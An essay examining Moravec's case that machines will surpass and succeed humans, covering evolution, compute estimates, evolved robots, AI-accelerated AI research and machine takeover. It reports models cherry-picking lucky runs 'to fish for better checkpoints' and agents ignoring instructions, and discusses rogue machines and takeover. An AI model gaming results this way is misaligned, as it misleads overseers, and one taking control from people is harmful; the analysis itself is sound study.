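Moravec's main evidence that evolution did not need great luck is that intelligence evolved several times. Octopuses are molluscs, like snails and clams. Shulman and Bostrom say that the last ancestor octopuses share with people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. The octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet, and its optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so its eye has no blind spot. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The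 octopus probes the bowl, returns to its den several times, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

Birds separated from our line about 300 million years ago. They use other parts of the brain for much of what mammals do with the cortex. According to Moravec, crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people manage three or four. Shulman and Bostrom describe Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Moravec reports that some domestic elephants in India stuffed mud into the bells around their necks to steal bananas at night.

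Several of Moravec's examples are anecdotes, but the experiments Shulman and Bostrom cite support the general point. Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved separately in animals whose common ancestors had little or none of them.

### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They compare a world where simple improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life produce intelligence, with one where evolution needs so much luck that only one living planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution produced its ancestors, so our existence doesn't tell us which is true. If intelligence is that rare, Moravec's 10^18 covers only the experiments on a planet where it evolved and leaves out those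 on all the planets where it didn't.

How much force this objection has depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you know that you are one of the people created. Philosophers defend two rules for what you should believe:

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption.** You should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Since you would find yourself existing in either case, heads and tails remain equally likely.
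- **The Self-Indication Assumption.** You should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads.

The Self-Indication Assumption makes it about 10^1000 times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it evolves rarely, because easy evolution would produce that many more civilisations like ours. This would support Moravec's premise whatever biologists discovered, short of near-certain proof to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the case for the premise depends on the details of evolutionary history.

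### What independent evolution rules out

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed to produce us happened at least once on our own line, but not that anything similar happened on other branches. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Our existence doesn't depend on echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

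The same reasoning applies to octopuses and crows. If the path from a wormlike ancestor to learning and tool use had needed extraordinary luck, we should expect to find those abilities only among our own ancestors and close relatives. Several kinds of luck remain possible:

- **Luck before the common ancestor.** All these animals inherited nerve cells, and they share the same planet. Nerve cells may have been very hard to evolve, and current models of them may miss something important.
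- **A hidden advantage in the common ancestor.** Eyes evolved in many lines, but they all use light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. An equally obscure inheritance may have made large brains possible.
- **Brains that don't scale up.** An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't grow into a general reasoner.
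- **The last stretch to human intelligence.** This happened only once. But people took over the role of dominant tool user and outlived every other human-like species, so the lack of a second example is weak evidence that the step was hard.

Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that this is a large part of the time for which the Earth can support life, which he put at about ten billion years and newer estimates put at about five and a half billion. There is no obvious reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier, so Carter inferred that it is much longer and that most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

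Hanson used a similar model to set an upper limit on how many lucky steps there could have been. He imagined a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks, and supposed that we hear only about burglars who succeed. In those cases, even a lock that takes a million years on average must have opened within the hour. The hard locks in successful burglaries therefore all take about the same time, and the time left over is about as long as each of them took.

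In this model, if a planet completes *n* hard steps within its habitable period, the chance that it finishes within a fraction *f* of that period is *f^n*. About 4.4 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, or 0.8 of the total. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would finish this early, and with 20 steps, only 1% would. Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on hundreds of improbable steps, and the model allows at most about one such step in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But it doesn't limit how improbable a single step was.

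Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's luck, because they can study the brains it produced. This makes the third premise stronger than a comparison of search methods suggests. How much stronger depends on how much engineers can learn from a brain, and nobody can yet record all the neurons in a mammal's brain.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI included an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains in history. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list her inputs:

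- Time since the first neurons: about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- Animals alive at any moment: 10^21.
- Computation per animal: 10^4 FLOP/s, about that of a nematode worm.
- Total: 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

The largest AI training runs of 2026 use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred trillion times less than 10^41 FLOP. The two largest AI sites, working together at full speed, would need about 1.6 trillion years to do that much computation.

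This total of 10^41 FLOP implies far more experiments than Moravec counted. A nematode that lives for about two weeks does roughly 10^10 FLOP in its life, so the total is enough for 10^31 such lives, ten trillion times his 10^18. Cotra included every animal with neurons, whereas Moravec's figure makes sense only for our own ancestors and their relatives.

The total computation implied by Moravec's count of 10^18 trials depends heavily on the size of each trial. If every trial were a nematode's life, the total would be 10^28 FLOP, only ten times as much as the largest training runs. If every trial were thirty years of a human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^42 FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for all animals.

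Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation from about 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution within one year would take a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their lowest estimate of the computation needed per neuron, about 1 FLOP/s, gives 10^34 FLOP/s, so the lower end should be a thousand times higher. The table shows the corrected range in total FLOP, along with some estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected.

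| What the estimate includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| All animal brains (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| All animal brains, with simple to detailed neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra's total plus a simplified environment | Still about 10^41 |
| Cotra's total with an allowance for evolution's luck | Up to 10^47 |
| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

Cotra's figure of 10^41 could be far too low because it leaves out the environment the animals lived in. Natural selection tested each body against real food, weather and predators, which a computer would have to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* objects to treating the figure as an upper limit for this reason. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment has to be realistic, since a program can learn abstract reasoning from games or mathematics. Current language models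 are evidence for their view on reasoning, because developers trained them mainly on text, but physical skills may still require a realistic environment.

The figure could also be far too high, because natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and selection often worked against bigger brains, which use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Engineers could avoid this waste by selecting directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to estimate it. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10^16 FLOP, about ten seconds of work for one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate is too uncertain to predict how much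 computation a more efficient search would need, but it does show that copying evolution without major shortcuts is not feasible.

### Robots bred by selection

Researchers have run much smaller versions of evolution on simulated robots. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Karl Sims (1994) bred simulated animals made of blocks and joints. Their bodies and the neural networks that controlled their muscles could mutate. A typical run had 300 creatures per generation. The program tested each one, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest by copying, combining and mutating the survivors' genes. A hundred generations, or up to 30,000 tests, took about three hours on a supercomputer. Separate runs selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following a target, or winning control of a cube.

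Sims's creatures evolved many effective ways of moving, including some he thought would be hard to design by hand. They also exploited flaws in the tests. For example, a creature scored on speed can do well by being tall and falling over. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's page about the project, mentions a video of such outtakes. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* reports that several researchers later reproduced this kind of work on standard PCs.

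In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack turned evolved designs into real machines. Their program varied the arrangement of bars, motors and artificial neurons, and selected for the distance a machine could crawl. It used populations of 200 for 300 to 600 generations, or 60,000 to 120,000 tests. A 3D printer made the bodies of the best designs, people snapped in the motors, and the machines crawled across the floor.

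Sam Kriegman's laboratory at Northwestern University and its partners found a much faster method, but it doesn't use selection. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, started with a soft rectangular body that had 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. After each simulation, the program calculated how moving or resizing each hole and moving each muscle would affect the robot's speed, then changed them all at once. Ten simulations took less than 30 seconds on a laptop and turned a robot that barely moved into one that travelled half its body length per second. The average over 100 random starting points was 0.45 body lengths per second. Random search, also limited to ten designs, achieved almost nothing.

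The program usually produced bodies with two or three legs, although nobody had programmed it to make legs. The team cast one design in silicone and drove its muscles with compressed air, and the resulting robot moved faster than an unimproved one. According to Matthews and colleagues, evolutionary methods often test thousands or millions of virtual robots before producing one worth building, because most of the effort goes into designs that fail.

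In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) searched for ways to join up to five motorised legs, each with its own battery and computer. There are about 10^11 possible bodies. For each body it tested, the program trained a new controller for a million time steps, about 14 hours of simulated movement, and scored it on stable, efficient walking. The team built one three-legged, one four-legged and one five-legged design from the search, and these robots moved over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training.

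The search in the paper used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model chooses the next design to test based on the results so far. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) instead describes the search as Darwinian mutation and selection. The engineers also helped the search by restricting the runs that produced the three-legged design to taller, symmetrical bodies with paired legs.

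Evolving a body and its controller together still takes a lot of computation. *ECo-MoE* (2026) explains that every generation brings new bodies that have to learn to move, whereas a robot with a fixed body learns only once. It describes a 2025 project that evolved simulated robots with internal skeletons on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, and reduced the computation by training one controller for all the bodies. *ECo-MoE* extends this by combining several controllers, with weights that depend on the robot's genes.

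Selection can also discard good bodies too early. A mutated body often moves badly at first because its controller is suited to the old body. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) cites a study in which, according to its title, evolving body and brain together "consistently fails to select for morphological potential".

### How engineers make robots now

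People design and train commercial robots rather than evolving them. According to Yu and colleagues, people chose the body plan of every legged robot that worked outdoors before theirs. Developers then train a neural network to control that body, using recorded examples, simulated practice or both.

Training can involve a lot of trial and error, but it gets more information from each trial than natural selection does. An animal's survival or death is a single result for its whole set of genes, and its offspring's mutations are random. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. One pass through a network with a billion parameters does this for all of them, using only a few times as much computation as running the network. This is the best evidence for Moravec's third premise, though it applies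 mainly to software.

Gradient descent improves a design step by step, so it can stop at one that is better than similar designs even if a very different design would be better still. It also needs a simulator that can calculate how each change affects the result. Matthews and colleagues warn that their method may not work with metal parts and rotating motors. They add that no one has proved that the familiar four-legged and human-like bodies are the best ones for the jobs robots do.

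## The argument that machines will surpass biological intelligence

Engineers who can study brains and test designs efficiently might match human intelligence and then stop there. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that they would not stop. Properly educated human-like robots, he wrote, would "outperform us in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical". The case for this conclusion has three premises:

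1. The mind's abilities come from physical processes that a computer can reproduce.
2. Nothing stops progress at the human level.
3. Machines will speed up their own improvement.

The first two are enough for machines to surpass people eventually, provided that people keep developing them. The third affects how soon it happens.

### Whether a computer can reproduce the mind's abilities

Moravec split the first premise into two claims. The first is that the structure and behaviour of living things arise entirely from physical law, and the second is that physical law is computable, meaning that a computer can simulate it. To support the first, he cited biologists' success in finding the mechanisms of life and mind, though so far mostly the simpler ones. He also cited programs that read print, recognise speech and guide robot arms by feel as evidence that simple functions can combine into higher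 abilities. To support the second, he cited simulations of phenomena from car crashes to the forces between quarks. These examples make the premise plausible but don't prove that every process in the brain is computable, and he allowed "room for brilliant people to disagree".

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, disagrees with the second half of the argument. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove, and Gödel showed how to construct it. Penrose argued that a mathematician who trusts the rules can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's understanding goes beyond the rules. Since a computer program is also a set of rules, he concluded that mathematical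 understanding is not a computation and that, because the brain is physical, physics must include a process no computer can simulate. He looked for this process in the collapse of quantum states, the change from several possibilities to one. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, proposed that the collapse happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help to give cells their shape.

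The usual objection is that Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. A mathematician can see that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, but the rules themselves can prove that too. If a person's reasoning followed some enormous set of rules, that person might have no way of telling whether the rules were consistent, and so would have no advantage over the program.

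Penrose's argument requires new physics as well as quantum effects, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system. The simulation time can grow exponentially with the system's size, but the simulation is still possible. The new physics also has to affect how neurons behave. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that a quantum state in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's inputs and put the time at up to 10^-4 seconds, which is still too short unless something in the cell protects the state.

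In the 1998 exchange among Moravec, Hanson and others, Paul Hughes raised a milder version of the idea. He suggested that networks of microtubules inside each neuron might take part in the brain's computation, and that Moravec would then have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would only delay brain-level hardware, by between six and seven doublings. Moravec replied that he had measured what the retina accomplishes as a whole, so his figure already covered every mechanism inside its cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody suspects. This reasoning is sound for the retina, but his estimate would miss any mechanism that only the cortex uses.

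Wlodzislaw Duch, also a physicist by training, answered Hughes more bluntly. He saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and pointed out that the Hodgkin–Huxley model describes neurons in the laboratory very well without them. He added that every cell with a nucleus has microtubules, and asked why our minds then depend so much on our brains. He wanted their supporters to begin by explaining the behaviour of the paramecium, a single-celled organism with no neurons. His point about other cells is weaker, because ion channels are also widespread and neurons certainly use those to compute. Bostrom also called the Hameroff–Penrose idea implausible, and assumed in his forecast that quantum effects make no difference to high-level models of the brain.

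### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, raised a different problem in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

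Some critics replied that the man is only a part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, work in his head and still not understand Chinese. The critics then said that his head would contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. Philosophers have not settled the question.

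Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it cannot show that machines will perform worse than people. Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. The comparison may hold for understanding or feeling, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a proof is valid whether or not its author understood it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only what an intellect can do and leaves open whether it is conscious.

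### What machines have that brains lack

In the same 1998 exchange, Moravec wrote that the brain is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components", which limit the methods it can use, while a computer's fast processors can carry out long chains of steps. Bostrom gave figures for the difference in speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has emphasised that digital systems can share what they learn much faster than people can. In talks since 2023, he has estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information.

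| | Human brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one component | 200 spikes per second | 2 billion cycles per second | 10 million |
| Speed of a signal | Up to 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second, by light | 2.5 million |
| Information passed on at once | 100 bits in a sentence | 8 × 10^12 bits in a trillion 8-bit parameters | 80 billion |

These speed ratios exaggerate the practical advantage. A language model that produces 100 tokens per second writes about 75 words in the time a person says two or three, so it is about thirty times faster rather than ten million times. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. But faster signals also allow a machine to be larger. A signal takes over a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres, so a machine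 the size of a small country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does. Its size would not be limited by the birth canal, nor its power use by the brain's 20 watts.

The third row matters most for learning. At three seconds per sentence, a person would need about 7,600 years to speak as many bits as a trillion-parameter model contains. Copying the model over a fast network takes minutes, and the copy has every skill of the original. Hinton adds that thousands of copies can study different material at the same time and then average the changes to their parameters, so that each copy learns from what all of them saw. People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike. However, only models with the same design can share parameters, and identical copies also share their mistakes.

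Hinton has also observed that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion. He thinks this suggests that digital networks may have a better learning method than the brain. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, notes in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (2026) that the best models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn reliably from continuing experience, and fail in surprising ways. A person has about 100 trillion connections to adjust in a billion seconds of life, so the brain has to learn from little experience, while a model has far fewer connections and a vast amount of text. Each is better at the problem it faces, so machines can be ahead in knowledge and behind in learning a new job.

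### What could hold machines back

**Energy.** The brain shows that intelligence can run on very little energy, and most installed AI hardware is still far less efficient. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, Hinton accepted that biological computation needs much less energy, but argued that digital computation is better wherever energy is cheap. On this view, efficiency limits how many machines can think and at what price, but not how well each one thinks.

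Physical limits will eventually end the exponential growth in computing. Bostrom pointed out that a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information, and that a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time. Those limits are remote, and a nearer one is the energy that chips lose as heat. Nvidia's most advanced workstation could do about 2.5 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second on 20 watts, while Landauer's principle would allow about 10^19 for today's type of circuit. Closing that 40,000-fold gap would take about 15 doublings, or 35 years at the past two decades' pace of one doubling every 2.3 years. Progress will probably slow well before then, because reliable switches need much more than the minimum energy. But no known law puts a ceiling close to the human level, and it would be a coincidence if one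 did, since skulls and food supplies set the brain's size.

Faster thinking does not make cells grow faster, so slow experiments can limit how much time a machine saves. *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The model used the results of each batch to plan the next, while people prepared the chemicals and loaded the plates. It cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, but the project took six months to complete only six rounds. If laboratory work takes 90% of a project's time, even instant thinking would shorten the project by only 10%.

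This objection is serious for biology, medicine and engineering, but much weaker for mathematics and software. Machines can also reduce the delay by running many experiments in parallel or choosing better ones. Slower progress in the physical sciences would postpone machines surpassing people at every task, but it would not give people an advantage, because they have to wait for the same experiments.

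### Where AI is already ahead

Mathematics is the clearest case. Naam notes that AI systems have found counterexamples to major conjectures. By October 2026 OpenAI had reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions.

The result also bears on Penrose's claim that computers lack mathematical insight. It doesn't refute his argument from Gödel, which concerns what a set of rules could ever prove, but it leaves little reason to expect that this limit, if it exists, will stop machines from doing mathematics better than mathematicians.

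Naam says AI succeeded early in mathematics because a computer can generate unlimited practice material for formal proof and check each answer almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. The same is true of chess, Go and parts of programming. He calls AI's ability in such fields narrow superintelligence, as distinct from broad superintelligence.

AI does worse where nobody can check an answer quickly:

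- **Choosing questions.** Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- **Judging proposals.** Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models are no better, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026).
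- **Finishing paid work.** Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results on a set of online freelance projects that includes architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, so it still failed at five projects out of six.

The second test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever the experts were wrong. The freelance results don't have this weakness. Those results and the physical skills that robots still lack show that machines have not yet surpassed people at every task, though the rate on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in nine months.

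### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

Machines could overtake people at AI research. If they did, progress might accelerate, because each better system would help build the next. Evidence from 2026 supports the premise for some parts of research and counts against it for others.

AI's best result is in choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI systems and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. Participants only planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Measured against the best human attempt at each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could typically match a 40-hour human result in about 17 hours. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of AI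 systems on this test has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

Progress in the models' final scores did not accelerate in the same way. Relative to the experts, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The uncertainty in the 2.3 is also large, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback and gave them to the models ready-made, so the models did not have to choose what to work on.

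Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested that missing ability for Epoch AI. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to be adapted from existing techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for making training slower. Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results, which Fable 5's notes describe as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as inventing one.

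This was a single invention, and the models that had not seen the answer were older than Opus 5.5, but a second experiment points the same way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The papers' human authors rejected both attempts. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of their budget unspent. The human authors knew that a machine had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, but that preference doesn't explain why the agents left money unspent and ignored instructions.

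Inside the AI companies, the systems help much more than these failures suggest, because people supply the direction:

- At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.
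- Staff there credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models, as the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes. One researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas.
- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work from a short instruction in 26% of AI research tasks by August, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

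The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica adds that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

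Anthropic's employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but progress did not become 12 times as fast. People may overrate their own gains, the newest models may not have had time to affect the results, or research may be limited by something else, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

A speed-up also differs from a runaway. Suppose that outside effort alone would improve AI at a rate *a*, and that each unit of improvement adds *g* more by making research better. The total rate *r* is then:

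*r = a + g × r, so r = a ÷ (1 − g)*

With *g* at 0.5, progress doubles in speed but doesn't keep accelerating. The loop can sustain itself without increasing outside effort only when *g* reaches 1. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to a *g* of 0.47 if AI caused all of the acceleration, and even its upper figure of 2.9 gives 0.66. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *g* between 0.1 and 0.2. *g* should rise as machines take over more of the work and fall as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend continues and carries over to the leading companies, it would raise one forecasting model's probability of a runaway driven only by better choice of experiments from 51% to 88%.

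The evidence therefore supports the weaker form of the third premise, that machines speed up their own improvement, but does not prove that a runaway will follow. Even if *g* never reaches 1, machines can still surpass people, at a pace that depends on how much money, computing power and human effort go into the work.

### From surpassing people to succeeding them

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would do everything better than people, and also that cultural change would sweep humanity aside and its "own artificial progeny" would take its place. Our ancestors passed on little except genes, he reasoned, while we also pass on a growing body of knowledge in books and computers. That culture still depends on people to maintain it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will no longer depend on us, and our genes will have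 lost an evolutionary race.

Even if every step is right, Moravec's argument shows only that culture *could* continue without people. Machines could surpass people in ability without taking control from them, just as a company's owner can employ people who are better than the owner at every job in the firm and still own it. To conclude that machines will take over from people, Moravec also needs the premise that machines will come to control what people now control, and that people will be unable or unwilling to prevent it.

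Moravec's later essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) describes a future without that premise. It still calls the machines a "worthy successor", but people remain in charge on Earth after robots have surpassed them. Only humans vote, and they live on taxes from the automated companies, like pensioners. They also require every company to build the law into its software's motives, so that the machines want to obey. Moravec saw no cruelty in this, because a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role". People who want to become machines must give up their vote and leave the planet. In space, where no human law applies, minds compete freely, and those that fall behind lose their matter and energy to others.

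The book and the essay agree about what machines will be able to do but differ about who will govern them. A peaceful outcome depends on people being able to build lasting motives into minds much cleverer than their own. Moravec thought companies with built-in laws would be extraordinarily trustworthy, but expected that accidents or malice would occasionally produce a rogue, which the others would have to suppress. In 1998, Bostrom called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligent machines would stay harmless. He also expected development to continue without a guarantee, either because pressures such as profit would be too strong or because some people would not regard gradual displacement as a bad outcome.

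The last possibility brings in the other missing premise, which concerns value. Calling machines our heirs, rather than just our replacements, implies that they would carry on something worth keeping. Moravec's candidate is culture, including accumulated human knowledge. But machines could hold all of that knowledge and use it for purposes that nobody now living would endorse. He expected them to stay decent because very long-lived minds need a good reputation to trade with one another. That gives machines a reason to keep their promises to other powerful machines, but much less reason to care about people, who would have little to trade.

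Searle's objection makes no difference to how well machines perform, but it matters a great deal to whether they should replace us. If machines do everything people do but experience nothing, a world of machines alone might contain mathematics but no one who enjoys it. People who think experience is what makes a life worth living would regard this succession as a total loss, though those who value knowledge or achievement for its own sake might not. Parents can welcome gifted children without agreeing to disappear, so even someone who is sure that machines can have experiences as rich as ours would need a further argument that they should replace us.
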